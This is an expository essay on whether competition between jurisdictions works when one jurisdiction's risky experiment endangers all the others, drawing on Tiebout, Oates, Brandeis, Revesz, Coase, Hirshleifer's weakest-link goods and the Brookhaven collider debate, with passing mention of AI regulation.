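# Whether jurisdictional competition works when one jurisdiction's experiment endangers every other

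## Why let jurisdictions compete, and what the argument assumes

Jurisdictional competition is rivalry between governments, which use their rules, taxes and services to attract residents, firms and capital. A jurisdiction is any territory with its own power to make rules, such as a town, a state in a federation, or a country. Economists and constitutional lawyers have defended this rivalry on two grounds for most of a century. The first is that people want different things from government, and where governments differ, people can settle under the one that suits them. The second is that nobody knows in advance which policies work, so one place can try a policy while the others watch.

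Both arguments were first made about ordinary local matters such as schools, beaches and police patrols, and the most famous legal case was about the sale of ice. A badly kept beach harms nobody three towns away, but an escaped pathogen, a failed reactor or an advanced AI system might harm many people who never lived under the rules that allowed the harm. How far the case for competition holds for such technologies depends on its assumptions.

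### Choosing a town as one chooses a shop

Competition between towns entered economic theory as an answer to a puzzle about public goods. The economist Paul Samuelson defined a public good as one that each person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. National defence is the usual example. To supply the right amount, a government has to know what people would pay for it, but people have a reason to hide this. A resident who understates how much they value street patrols can expect a lower tax bill for the same patrols. Samuelson and fellow economist Richard Musgrave concluded that no market could determine how much to supply.

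Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that this was true of national spending but need not be true of local spending. He pictured a city resident about to move to the suburbs. If the resident has children, good schools matter; someone else may care about beaches, parks, roads, parking or a municipal golf course. Each suburb's services and taxes are already more or less set, so the resident chooses among suburbs as a shopper chooses among goods at different prices. Moving, or deciding not to, reveals what the household wants. A family that pretends not to care about schools ends up in a town with poor ones, so it no longer has a reason to pretend.

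Economists call this process Tiebout sorting. It depends on exit, which means leaving a jurisdiction because one dislikes its rules and moving to another. Boadway and Tremblay, two economists who reassessed the model, contrast exit with voice, the attempt to change a government's policy from within.

Fischel (2006), in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, traces the idea to a graduate seminar that Musgrave taught at Michigan in the early 1950s, where Tiebout presented it so jokingly that Musgrave could not tell how serious he was. Few economists took up Tiebout's published article until 1969, when Wallace Oates connected it with property taxes and house prices.

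Competition also puts pressure on officials. Tiebout remarked in a footnote that a city manager whose taxes are higher than those of similar towns will soon lose their job, since voters dislike taxes and can look up what the neighbours pay. He suspected that city managers feel this pressure more than managers of private firms do.

The argument goes through only in a simplified world, whose seven features Tiebout listed. In plain words:

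1. People move freely, and go wherever the mix of services and taxes suits their fixed tastes best.
2. They know exactly what every community offers and charges, and act on it.
3. They have a large number of communities to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody down. One may imagine that everyone lives on dividends.
5. No community's services help or harm people in another community.
6. Every mix of services has an ideal number of residents, at which the cost per head is lowest, because something such as land or beach is in fixed supply.
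7. Communities below that size try to attract people, those above it try to shed them, and those at it try to stay as they are.

The last two limit the number of towns. Tiebout noted that without some fixed resource, the model could end with each person as his own municipal government.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that people can move freely, which Tiebout knew was false. In his example, lifeguards across the country win higher wages, and taxes rise in every beach town. Residents who hardly care about beaches will move inland only if the tax saving covers the cost of moving. Otherwise they stay, and the town keeps buying lifeguards they do not want. The more it costs to move, the worse towns' budgets match what their residents want. Tiebout defended the assumption by pointing out that shopping trips cost something too. Fischel adds that a household that has to move anyway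 can compare public services at almost no extra cost, though he also notes that American households had been moving less often in the decades before he wrote.

Tiebout's result can fail even when people can move freely. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) surveys later models that combine free movement with majority votes on each town's services. In some of these models, towns end up the wrong size, with the wrong mix of residents. Adding profit-seeking developers who build whole communities and charge for entry can restore Tiebout's result, but the survey concedes that this assumption is generally unrealistic.

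The evidence on whether people sort themselves between communities is mixed. Sorting should make communities differ more over time, but according to Agrawal and colleagues, Rhode and Strumpf found that communities had grown more alike. Eberts and Gronberg, however, found that incomes vary less within school districts where a metropolitan area has more districts to choose from. Banzhaf and Walsh found that people moved into areas where toxic industrial pollution had fallen. This last result is the most useful here because it concerns a danger rather than an amenity, but a family can escape that danger by moving to a cleaner area.

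### When the neighbours matter

Assumption 5 rules out spillovers, which are costs or benefits of one jurisdiction's choice that fall on people outside it. Tiebout relaxed this assumption himself in a couple of short paragraphs near the end of the 1956 article. He observed that a town is better off if its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, and worse off if the neighbour's law enforcement is inadequate. Where such effects are important enough, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated." He pointed to American policing, in which the sheriff, the state police and the FBI exist partly because local forces cannot handle everything. He also thought the problem was less severe because suburbs with similar tastes tend to lie side by side, as in Westchester outside New York.

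The shopping analogy fits these cases badly. A household can avoid poor policing in its own town by choosing a different town, but it did not choose the policing in the next town over and cannot vote there. It can still move farther away, and a few miles may be enough to protect it from burglars.

Five years later, Tiebout (1961) returned to the matter in *An Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization*, using mosquito control as his example. A ring of communities sprays, but one community, A, does not. Its residents get fewer bites and pay nothing. If people should pay for what benefits them, A owes its neighbours money, and Tiebout gave a higher level of government the job of deciding how much. He noted that in practice such governments tend to set minimum standards instead of arranging payments, and called these standards "a substitute for intercommunity transfers." Once A has to spray,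 its neighbours get more out of their own spraying, and a town that wants to do more than the minimum may do so at its own expense.

The founder of the theory of competing towns proposed the minimum rule, a common standard that jurisdictions may exceed but not fall below. His example involves only a minor harm, mosquito bites. His version also relies on a government above the towns that can impose the standard, and countries have no such government above them.

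### The gain from letting each place decide

Unlike Tiebout's model, Oates's does not require people to move, as Fischel points out, and this makes it the stronger defence of local choice. In 1972 Oates took where people live as given and asked when each locality should set its own level of a service and when a central government should set one level for all. His answer, the decentralization theorem, has two conditions. The service must affect only residents of the jurisdiction that supplies it, and it must cost the same whether a local or a central government supplies it. If both hold, local governments that each provide the best level for their own residents do at least as well as a central government that provides any uniform level. *Optimal fiscal federalism*, a later paper, describes the approach as a balance between two inefficiencies, the needless uniformity of central provision and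 the spillovers of local provision.

Suppose two towns of equal size, Easton and Weston, are deciding how many hours a week to open their libraries. Each weekly hour costs every household $20 a year. In Easton, the value of a further hour to a household starts at $60 a year and falls by a dollar with each hour added. In Weston, it starts at $40 and falls at the same rate. Each town should add hours until the next one is worth only the $20 it costs, which gives Easton 40 hours and Weston 20. A central library board that had to set the same hours for both towns would do best with 30.

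| Town | Hours it would choose | Net benefit per household at its own choice | Net benefit per household at 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | 40 | $800 | $750 |
| Weston | 20 | $200 | $150 |

Uniformity costs every household $50, because Easton goes without ten hours that it values at more than their cost and Weston pays for ten that it values at less. If Easton instead wanted 32 hours and Weston 28, the common level of 30 would cost each household only $2. Shrinking the gap in tastes to a fifth of its former size cuts the loss to a twenty-fifth. Wallis and Oates (1988) state more generally, in *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, that a uniform level of a service does little harm where the best level varies little from place to place.

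Savings from scale can reverse the result. If a single board could run both libraries in the first pair of towns for $18 an hour per household instead of $20, it would open them for 32 hours, and the average household would come out $512 ahead, against $500 when the towns decide separately. Wallis and Oates mention zoos and museums as examples, since even a small one needs a large outlay. They also document a shift towards larger units of government in the United States, where the local share of state and local tax revenue fell from 82 per cent in 1902 to 43 per cent in 1982. They attribute much of the growth in state spending to new services, including highways, and a highway network needs a government larger than any one of the towns it links.

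Critics of the theorem object that a central government need not treat every place alike. Agrawal and colleagues partly agree, noting that schools and policing differ between neighbourhoods of a single city, so uniformity within a jurisdiction is only an approximation. A limit that matters more for dangerous technologies is that Oates compared local choice with a uniform level, which is more restrictive than a minimum. A floor of 20 hours would leave both invented towns exactly where they want to be, and a higher floor would make Weston worse off but wouldn't affect Easton until it passed 40. The theorem is therefore a weaker argument against minimum rules than against full uniformity, even where no spillover exists.

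### An ice plant in Oklahoma City

The second defence of competition, the laboratories argument, is that one jurisdiction can test a policy and the others can learn from the result. Its best-known statement comes from a dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), a US Supreme Court case. A 1925 Oklahoma law had declared the making and selling of ice a public business. Anyone entering it needed a licence from a state commission, which could refuse if existing plants already met local needs. The New State Ice Company had a licence and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City. Liebmann bought land there and began building a rival plant without applying for a licence, and the company sued to stop him.

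The majority sided with Liebmann. It considered selling ice an ordinary trade, like baking or shoemaking, and thought the law tended to create a monopoly. It also reasoned that calling a restriction experimental did not exempt it from the Constitution.

Justice Louis Brandeis disagreed. He was writing in the depth of the Depression, which many people blamed on unbridled competition, and he did not claim to know whether they were right. He called the economic and social sciences "largely uncharted seas." Trial and error had served science and invention well, and he wanted governments to have the same freedom to experiment. He thought an incidental benefit of federalism was that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory," testing new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Politicians still use the image, lately in disputes over who should regulate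 AI.

Brandeis gave no argument that the experiment would pose no risk to the rest of the country, and for ice he hardly needed one. Earlier in the dissent he had explained that ice plants serve a market "narrowly limited in area," because shipping is expensive relative to the price and the ice melts on the way. If licensing made ice scarce or expensive, Oklahomans would bear nearly all of the harm. Some of it could reach other states, since Brandeis himself noted how much of the nation's food supply depended on ice, but it is hard to imagine an ice law doing another state lasting damage, and Oklahoma could always repeal it. The phrase "if its citizens choose" also suits ice, because Oklahomans could consent through their legislature, and Kansans, who had no say, had little at stake.

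As the economics blog Conversable Economist points out, the case is ironic because Oklahoma's experiment was a law that would have stopped Liebmann's own experiment before it began. Private firms and new entrants test methods of production much as states test laws. Because a jurisdiction that is free to experiment can also forbid experiments, the number of separate governments is a poor measure of how much anyone is learning.

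Friedrich Hayek gave the idea of learning through rivalry its most general form in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002, translated from a 1968 lecture), where he described competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. Nobody would hold a race if the winner were known beforehand, and competition likewise justifies its considerable drawbacks only where its outcome is unpredictable. For the same reason, he admitted, nobody can check in the cases that matter whether competition found everything there was to find. One can only compare societies that rely on it with societies that do not. Hayek was writing about markets, and his argument applies less directly to governments, because a firm that guesses wrong may go bankrupt, while a government usually carries on and its residents bear the loss unless they leave. *Competition as an Ambiguous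 Discovery Procedure* (2013), a reappraisal of Hayek, argues that if nobody can foresee what an innovation will do, nobody can presume that it serves the common good. If a trial is worth running because its outcome is unpredictable, nobody can promise that the damage will be small.

Tiebout assumes that households know everything about the towns on offer, while Hayek thought competition would be useless if people already had the facts. Both defences require harm to stay in the place that chose the policy. Tiebout's also requires that people can leave, as does the laboratories argument if residents of a failed experiment are to have any remedy besides the next election. These conditions can fail together. A family can move away from a polluted town, but when one jurisdiction's mistake reaches all the others, moving offers little protection, however easy it is.

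## What changes when the harm crosses the border

In a hypothetical world of 50 jurisdictions of equal size, one can host an experiment worth 10 units to its residents. The experiment has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 5,000 units, spread evenly so that each jurisdiction loses 100.

The host's expected loss is 1 per cent of 100, or 1. It gains 10, so it goes ahead. The world's expected loss is 1 per cent of 5,000, or 50, and the other 49 jurisdictions bear 49 of that without sharing in the gain. If the whole loss fell on the host, it would weigh 50 against 10 and refuse. The host's information and its concern for its residents are the same in both cases, but it goes ahead in the first because most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

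Every other jurisdiction can reason the same way. If all 50 run such an experiment and the losses add up, each gains 10 and expects to lose 50, of which only 1 comes from its own experiment. A jurisdiction that abstains therefore gives up a gain of 10 to reduce its expected loss by 1.

| How many run the experiment | Average result for each that does | Average result for each that does not | All 50 together |
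|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| One | +9 | −1 | −40 |
| 49 | −39 | −49 | −1,960 |
| All 50 | −40 | – | −2,000 |

Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by going ahead whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if none had gone ahead. If the 50 experiments are independent, the chance that at least one ends in disaster is about 40 per cent.

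The host's decision depends on the number of jurisdictions. If the same world were divided into four, the host would bear a quarter of the expected loss, 12.5, and refuse. With five it would break even, and with more than five it would go ahead. Tiebout's households needed many communities to choose from, but each added jurisdiction also shrinks the share of a common danger that any one government takes into account. For the same reason, a large country has more cause for caution than a small one.

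For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone knows the odds and that the benefits stay at home. If the experiment also brought 2 to each of the other 49 jurisdictions, its total benefit would be 108 against an expected loss of 50, and it would be worth running for the world as a whole. A government may even refuse an experiment the world needs because much of the benefit would go elsewhere. Harm that crosses the border therefore makes the host's decision poor evidence of whether an experiment is a good idea, but does not by itself show that the experiment is a bad one.

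### Nowhere to move to

A resident who objects to the experiment gains nothing by leaving, because the expected loss is 1 in every jurisdiction. People elsewhere would benefit from moving to the host, because the gain of 10 goes there. Tiebout sorting would therefore draw people towards the government that created the danger. Voters who compared their own jurisdiction with the host would also see the host doing well until a disaster happened.

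If 49 jurisdictions ban the experiment, the firm behind it can still move to the fiftieth. Each of the 49 has then given up the chance to host the experiment and still expects to lose 1.

Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, has made the most sustained case for letting firms move in this way. His *Innovation Arbitrage, Technological Civil Disobedience & Spontaneous Deregulation* (2016) defines innovation arbitrage as the movement of innovators to jurisdictions with friendlier rules. Its main example is Comma.ai, a start-up that planned to sell a $999 kit to make ordinary cars partly self-driving. In October 2016 the federal road-safety agency urged the company to delay the kit until it could ensure that the product was safe. The founder, George Hotz, cancelled it and announced on Twitter, "Hello from Shenzhen, China." A month later he released the software for free, reasoning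 that the agency regulated only products for sale. Otto, which was developing self-driving trucks, tested one in Nevada despite the state's explicit warning and went on testing in Ohio, where officials were eager to have it.

The argument for this freedom is that caution can also cause deaths. Thierer and a colleague projected that if federal pre-approval slowed the spread of self-driving cars by 5 per cent, an additional 15,500 people would die on American roads over 31 years. The projection comes from an advocate, but the reasoning is sound where one government is simply too strict, because a firm that leaves can show that government the benefits it is forgoing. In *The Economist on Innovation Arbitrage* (2018), Thierer also credited the practice with spreading start-ups from Silicon Valley to other cities.

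When a state admits the vehicles, the crashes happen on its own roads. A driver in Nevada is in no danger from a truck in Ohio, and Ohioans can change their own law if the trials go badly. But when all 50 jurisdictions share a danger, a firm can move to one that lacks caution and still endanger the rest. Thierer himself granted that "many serious challenges will arise" when innovation can easily evade the law.

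Thierer took up the global case in a later paper, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He rejected a worldwide AI regulator and called bans and pauses futile, because many nations would never forgo capabilities that their adversaries were developing. He accepted international accords against some malicious uses, and precautionary rules for particular applications such as pervasive police use of facial recognition. In his argument about futility, as in the example, a single holdout can undo everyone else's restraint. This could mean either that restraint is pointless or that a rule has to reach the holdout. Thierer's better argument against the second conclusion is that trying to force a rule on unwilling countries might itself cause hostilities, or sacrifice liberty and useful technology.

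Governments still have some power over firms that leave. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes a game in which a government regulates conduct that harms its citizens, companies comply or try to evade the rules, and the government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. Extending the rules works best against a company that still wants customers in the country it left. Other governments have less leverage over an experiment that needs only a building and a willing host.

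### Whether competition lowers standards

An older worry is that when firms can move, governments will compete for investment by relaxing their rules until everyone lives under weaker rules than they want. This race to the bottom has long been a standard reason for making American environmental law federal. The legal scholar Peter Swire listed it as one of four such reasons, and the one that mattered most to arguments about the benefits of competition.

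*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) presents a model in which no such race occurs. Each jurisdiction sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. Capital goes wherever it earns the most after tax, while workers do not move. More capital raises wages, but a jurisdiction can attract it only by accepting lower taxes or dirtier air.

Competition then pushes the tax down until capital pays only for the public services it uses, such as police and fire protection. It also leads each jurisdiction to tighten its pollution limit until the wages residents would lose for slightly cleaner air equal what that air is worth to them. Those lost wages are the whole cost to society of the cleaner air, and only the residents breathe it, so the local choice is also best for society. In the example of the 50 jurisdictions, a government that bears the entire expected loss of 50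 turns down a project worth 10, however much it wants investment.

The result depends on its assumptions. If a jurisdiction taxes capital beyond the cost of services, perhaps because it has no better way to pay for schools, it has a reason to allow too much pollution, because each new factory brings in revenue as well as wages. Oates and Schwab also found distortions where a jurisdiction's workers differ, since the majority may not choose what is best for the whole community.

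Drawing on this work, the legal scholar Richard Revesz concluded in 1992 that there was no general case for federal minimum standards. He defended that conclusion in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997). Revesz treated the right to locate in a state as a good that states sell, and asked why competition among states should be harmful if competition among sellers of ordinary goods is healthy. He accepted that strategic behaviour between states can make rules too lax, but argued that it can equally make them too strict, in which case the remedy would be a federal ceiling.

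Revesz (1997) added in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* that a federal minimum standard might only move the competition between states to other areas of regulation. He imagined two states, one with weak environmental rules and strong worker protection, the other with the reverse. If the federal government imposes strong environmental rules on both, costs rise only in the first state, which may weaken worker protection to keep its industry. If worker safety is federalized as well, the states can still compete through consumer law or taxes.

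Several scholars disputed Revesz's account, and the models don't show how often real governments race to the bottom. But Revesz treated spillovers as a separate problem, and that distinction matters whichever side is right. He considered spillovers a compelling reason for federal rules wherever states are unlikely to settle the matter by bargaining. A state could keep its own air very clean while placing tall smokestacks next to its downwind border. That would not be a race to the bottom, but its neighbours would still breathe the smoke. The jurisdiction hosting the experiment is in the same position. It goes ahead even when no rival is bidding for the firm, because 49 of the 50 units of expected loss fall on other people. Oates and Schwab showed that competition is harmless when damage stays local, but their result doesn't address this problem.

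Revesz was also scathing about the existing federal rules, which gave states a further reason to export their pollution. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited the concentration of pollutants in each area's air, and a state could meet this minimum standard by sending its pollution elsewhere. At least fifteen states adopted plans that let plants comply by building taller smokestacks. The country had two stacks taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

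Revesz's remedy was to limit the pollution that crosses the border and let each state choose its own air quality. That suits sulphur dioxide, at least in principle, because an inspector can measure what leaves a chimney. But when an experiment carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, there is nothing to measure at the border. The only way to limit the neighbours' risk is to restrict the experiment or regulate the precautions around it, so for this kind of danger even Revesz's narrow remedy has to govern what happens inside the host jurisdiction.

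### Paying the host to stop

The decentralized way to deal with spillovers is to bargain. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if rights are clear and negotiation costs little, the people affected by a harm will strike a deal that leaves all of them better off. In the example, the host stands to gain 9 on balance, and the others expect to lose 49. Both sides would be better off if the others paid the host any amount between those figures to give up the experiment.

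Raising the money is harder. Ten jurisdictions could fund the deal by paying 0.95 each, but the other 39 would get the same safety for free, so every government has a reason to wait for others to pay. A jurisdiction can also abuse the deal by announcing an experiment it never wanted to run and asking for money to cancel it.

If all 50 jurisdictions are tempted to experiment, they can promise one another to abstain, without payments. Each is then better off by 40 than if everyone went ahead. But a jurisdiction that secretly breaks the agreement while the rest keep it gains 9, so the parties also have to agree on and pay for inspectors and some penalty for cheating.

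Revesz thought such bargains unlikely even over ordinary air pollution between American states. No rule settled when an upwind state had the right to pollute, the states had no generally accepted model of how much damage a given plant did downwind, and the set of affected states changed from plant to plant. That last obstacle disappears when every jurisdiction is always affected, though the number of parties is then as large as it can be. The other two obstacles get worse. A host that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 will calculate a worldwide expected loss of only 0.5, and will see no reason to stop or to accept a payment for stopping based on the other jurisdictions' estimate.

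A higher authority, where one exists, may not help much either. Revesz describes how Kentucky complained about a power plant just across the border in Indiana and lost. The Indiana plant had no pollution controls and emitted five times as much sulphur dioxide per unit of heat as a Kentucky plant whose owners had spent $138 million on cleaning equipment. The Cato Institute's *Why States, Not EPA, Should Set Pollution Standards* cites 25 years of federal failure to enforce the ban on interstate pollution.

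### Making the firm pay

Another approach lets any government host the experiment but makes the firm that runs it compensate anyone it harms. Suppose the firm collects the whole gain of 10. If it could pay damages of 5,000, its expected damages would be 50, so it would decline to run the experiment even without a regulator.

A firm can lose only what it has, so if it can pay at most 500, the disaster bankrupts it and the victims bear the remaining 4,500. Its expected payment is 1 per cent of 500, or 5, so it goes ahead. A firm with more than 1,000 to lose would hold back, because its expected payment would exceed 10. Liability therefore deters even companies that could cover just over a fifth of the damage, but it does little to deter a small company that can cause an enormous loss.

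Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. If the firm must buy cover for the full 5,000, an insurer will charge at least 50, and the firm will drop the project. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the laboratory and offer a lower premium for better precautions.

Required insurance works only if insurers can pay. An insurer with only 1,000 in reserves would expect to pay out 10 and could sell the policy for about 10, so the firm would be back to breaking even. Insurance moves money from places that escaped a loss to places that suffered one, and if a disaster strikes all 50 jurisdictions at once, there is nowhere to draw the money from. Insurers also set premiums from records of past losses, which a new kind of experiment does not have. And if one jurisdiction does not require insurance, or refuses to enforce foreign judgments, the firm can move there. An insurance requirement that prevented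 this would itself be a minimum rule for all jurisdictions.

Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains the legal difficulty using *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the English case behind much of the modern law on dangerous activities. Under that case, people who keep something dangerous on their land do so at their own peril, because they must pay if it escapes. Risks of irreversible catastrophe, Johnson writes, "are at everyone's peril." Nobody can compensate for the deaths of millions of people, so the prospect of damages hardly influences the decision whether to take the risk. When the US federal government runs the experiment, the statute that allows people to sue it for injuries offers only money after the event and does not cover policy judgements about which risks are acceptable.

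### What defenders of exit concede

The philosopher Robert Nozick was more enthusiastic about exit than Tiebout was. The last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a "framework for utopia" in which people found communities on any principles they like and anyone may leave. In the abstract version, one community affects another only by attracting its members. Nozick acknowledged that real communities affect one another in other ways and need some means of settling disputes. He gave a central authority the job of preventing invasions and judging conflicts that communities cannot resolve peacefully, but admitted that choosing such an authority and keeping it to that job was a problem.

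An earlier chapter of the book deals with risk, which Nozick found awkward for a theory built on individual rights. If an action violates someone's rights whenever it has any chance of harming them, almost everything is forbidden. If every risk is permissible as long as victims are compensated afterwards, people must live in fear of what others may do to them. He saw no principled way within the natural-rights tradition to decide how probable a harm must be before others may forbid the action. His own proposal allows people to prohibit dangerous conduct but requires them to compensate anyone the ban disadvantages, such as an epileptic who may not drive. He did not think they owed anything to a person they stop from playing Russian roulette on others.

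Under these principles, the 49 jurisdictions may stop the host. They must compensate it if the experiment is more like driving than Russian roulette. Nozick's test for this depends on how common an activity is and how much it matters in people's lives, so it is hard to apply to something nobody has done before.

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagined a world with enough islands for every group to live by its own rules. This world still has a central government, which protects the right to leave and deals with harms that one community inflicts on others. Nozick and Alexander favor exit about as strongly as any political writers, but neither relies on it to handle spillovers.

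### A collider on Long Island

Around 2000, a single host faced a question of this kind over a physics experiment. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, had built a machine on Long Island to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light and recreate the state of matter just after the Big Bang. Some people asked whether the collisions might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that, if stable and negatively charged, could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

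Physicists judged the danger negligible. Brookhaven's director appointed four of them to examine it, and in 1999 they reported that theory firmly excluded a catastrophe. They also noted that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon with comparable energy for billions of years without destroying it. A group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, reached the same conclusion after reasoning that strangelets would make stars explode in a way that is not observed. The collider started up in 2000 and did no harm.

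The critics mostly agreed that disaster was very unlikely, but they objected to how the reviewers had reasoned about risk. According to Johnson, one calculation the Brookhaven panel based on the Moon's survival showed only that the chance of destroying the Earth was no greater than about 1 in 10,000, which the panel called a comfortable margin. After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent complained, the panel refined the figure to 1 in 100,000 and withdrew the word "comfortable".

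In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent pointed out that a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing six billion people amounts to 60,000 expected deaths. The CERN group's main upper bound, 1 in 50 million, still allowed for 120 expected deaths. Both figures are upper bounds, and Kent stressed that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. He objected that the people running the experiment had never settled what chance of global catastrophe would be acceptable. He estimated that a limit consistent with ordinary radiation policy would be about 1 in 1,000 trillion a year. He also believed that the government had approved the experiment on the basis of the panel's original report, and he knew of no effort to seek new approval after the report was revised.

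Johnson cites the judge Richard Posner's observation that every member of the Brookhaven panel reviewing the risk either planned to take part in the research or wanted its results. CERN also stood to lose from doubts about safety, because it was planning a similar experiment that a delay at Brookhaven might have held up too. This gave the rival laboratory, normally a natural place to look for an independent critic, a stake in the outcome. Nobody outside the programme had to approve the risk, and nothing in the procedure would have required the United States to consider harm to people abroad, who made up more than 95% of those exposed.

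Kent wanted acceptable limits agreed in advance and assessed by experts with no stake in the experiment. Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, would have judges examine the assessors as well as their numbers, checking for conflicts of interest, institutional pressure and untested assumptions. Either reform would make a host's decision more careful. But an American court reviewing an American laboratory belongs to the host jurisdiction, and people in Brazil or India would depend on its willingness to consider the risk to them.

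## Whether shared dangers have a weakest-link structure, and when a minimum rule helps

Jurisdictions that share a danger also share the safety they produce, and the level of safety depends on how their efforts combine. Economists call the formula that combines them an aggregation rule. It takes the efforts of n parties, x₁ to xₙ, and gives the level of safety they all share, Q. Theories of public goods had usually assumed that efforts add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this assumption with two others.

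| Aggregation rule | Formula | Who can raise the level |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | Q = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Anyone |
| Weakest-link | Q = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Only the party doing least |
| Best-shot | Q = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Only a party that outdoes all the others |

His main example of a weakest link is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so extra height on the other dykes protects nobody. Brooks retells the example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*.

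Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with a city under siege. If the city's safety depends on a single wall whose strength reflects the total labour put into it, the summation rule applies. If attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, the weakest-link rule applies. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the best-shot rule applies.

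Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?* by the economist Scott Barrett, gives examples of global problems that differ in how many countries must act. One capable country could protect everyone from an asteroid by building a missile system to deflect it. Slowing climate change takes effort from many countries, but Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part, as eradicating smallpox did.

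### Free riding under each rule

Suppose ten identical jurisdictions share a danger. The first unit of safety is worth 10 to each of them, the second 8, the third 6, the fourth 4 and the fifth 2. Producing a unit costs 5.

Under the summation rule, a jurisdiction acting alone would pay for three units, because the third is worth 6 to it and the fourth only 4. Once three units exist, from any source, no jurisdiction will pay for another. Yet the fourth unit would be worth 40 to the ten jurisdictions together, and the fifth 20, so the group should have five. Each jurisdiction also hopes that another will pay for the first three.

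Under the weakest-link rule, the group has three units only if every jurisdiction produces three. When nine have done so, the tenth can pay 5 for a third unit that is worth 6 to it. If it stops at two, every jurisdiction gets only two, including itself, so it cannot free-ride on the others. The group should not want a fourth unit, which would cost the ten jurisdictions 50 in total and be worth 40.

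This is Hirshleifer's result that free riding is mildest under the weakest-link rule. He found it worst under the best-shot rule, but in Varian's model, as in this example, that rule does no worse than summation, with one jurisdiction producing three units when five would be best for the group.

Varian also shows that as a group of identical parties grows under the summation rule, the amount they produce stays the same while the amount they ought to produce rises. Under the weakest-link rule, neither amount changes. In the previous section's example, dividing the world into more jurisdictions made the host of a dangerous experiment more reckless. If shared dangers followed a pure weakest-link rule and all governments were alike, the number of governments would not matter.

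However, three units is only one of the outcomes that could last. If the other nine jurisdictions each produce one unit, the tenth gains nothing by producing more. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove that the parties can remain at any level from zero up to the lowest that any of them would choose for itself. Hirshleifer expected them to settle on the highest of these levels because they all prefer it, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments with people do not support this.

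Taking turns would help, because if each jurisdiction can see what the earlier ones did, the first can produce three units and rely on the rest to match it. Under the summation rule, however, Varian finds that taking turns never improves safety and sometimes reduces it, because the first party may do nothing and leave the work to a later one.

Uncertainty about other parties' costs can also reduce production. Suppose a jurisdiction thinks it equally likely that all the others will produce three units or that one of them, with high costs, will stop at one. A second unit is worth 8 if everyone else matches it and nothing if they don't. That averages 4, less than the cost of 5, so the jurisdiction stops at one. If they all have this doubt, they all stop at one, even if each was willing to produce three.

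Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, study uncertainty of this kind and offer two partial remedies. One is to share technology that makes safety cheaper, since reducing even one party's likely costs benefits everyone. The other is for the parties to talk before they act. But better technology changes nothing for some patterns of cost, and talk may be useless unless the parties can describe their situation in enough detail.

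Hirshleifer's result also weakens when the parties differ. If safety costs the tenth jurisdiction 9 a unit instead of 5, it stops at one unit, and so do the rest. Varian shows that the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. A larger group is more likely to contain a very reluctant member, so when costs differ, adding parties makes the system less reliable.

Brooks's more basic objection is that Anarchia is not a weakest-link case at all. He imagines a square island divided between two residents, A in the west and B in the east. If B builds nothing, A can still put a dyke around A's own half, including a stretch across the middle of the island. This costs 50% more than a dyke along A's coast alone, but A stays dry whatever B does. Likewise, a country that can protect itself from a shared danger, for instance by stockpiling vaccines, depends less on its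 most careless neighbour than the formula suggests.

### Which rule fits accidents

Take a danger for which no inner dyke exists, so that an accident in any jurisdiction harms all of them. If jurisdiction i has a chance pᵢ of an accident in a given year, and accidents happen independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If fifty jurisdictions each have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a shared disaster, the chance that at least one does is 4.9 per cent a year. If one of them becomes careless and its chance rises to 5 per cent, the combined chance rises to 9.5 per cent.

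| Fifty jurisdictions | Yearly chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| All at 0.1% | 4.9% |
| One at 5%, the rest at 0.1% | 9.5% |
| One at 5%, the rest at 0.05% | 7.3% |
| One at 5%, the rest perfectly safe | 5.0% |

Under a pure weakest-link rule, nothing the other 49 jurisdictions did would help while one remained careless. In this example, making those 49 perfectly safe would cut the total risk from 9.5 to 5 per cent, and bringing the careless one up to their standard would cut it to 4.9 per cent. When the separate chances are small, the total is close to their sum, so removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk does about the same good wherever it happens.

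But removing that risk takes more effort in some jurisdictions than in others. Suppose each unit of effort halves a jurisdiction's chance of an accident. One unit lowers the world's total risk by about 2.4 percentage points in the careless jurisdiction, but by less than 0.05 in a careful one. The jurisdictions' risks roughly add up, as under a summation rule, but a unit of effort reduces the total most where the least effort has been made.

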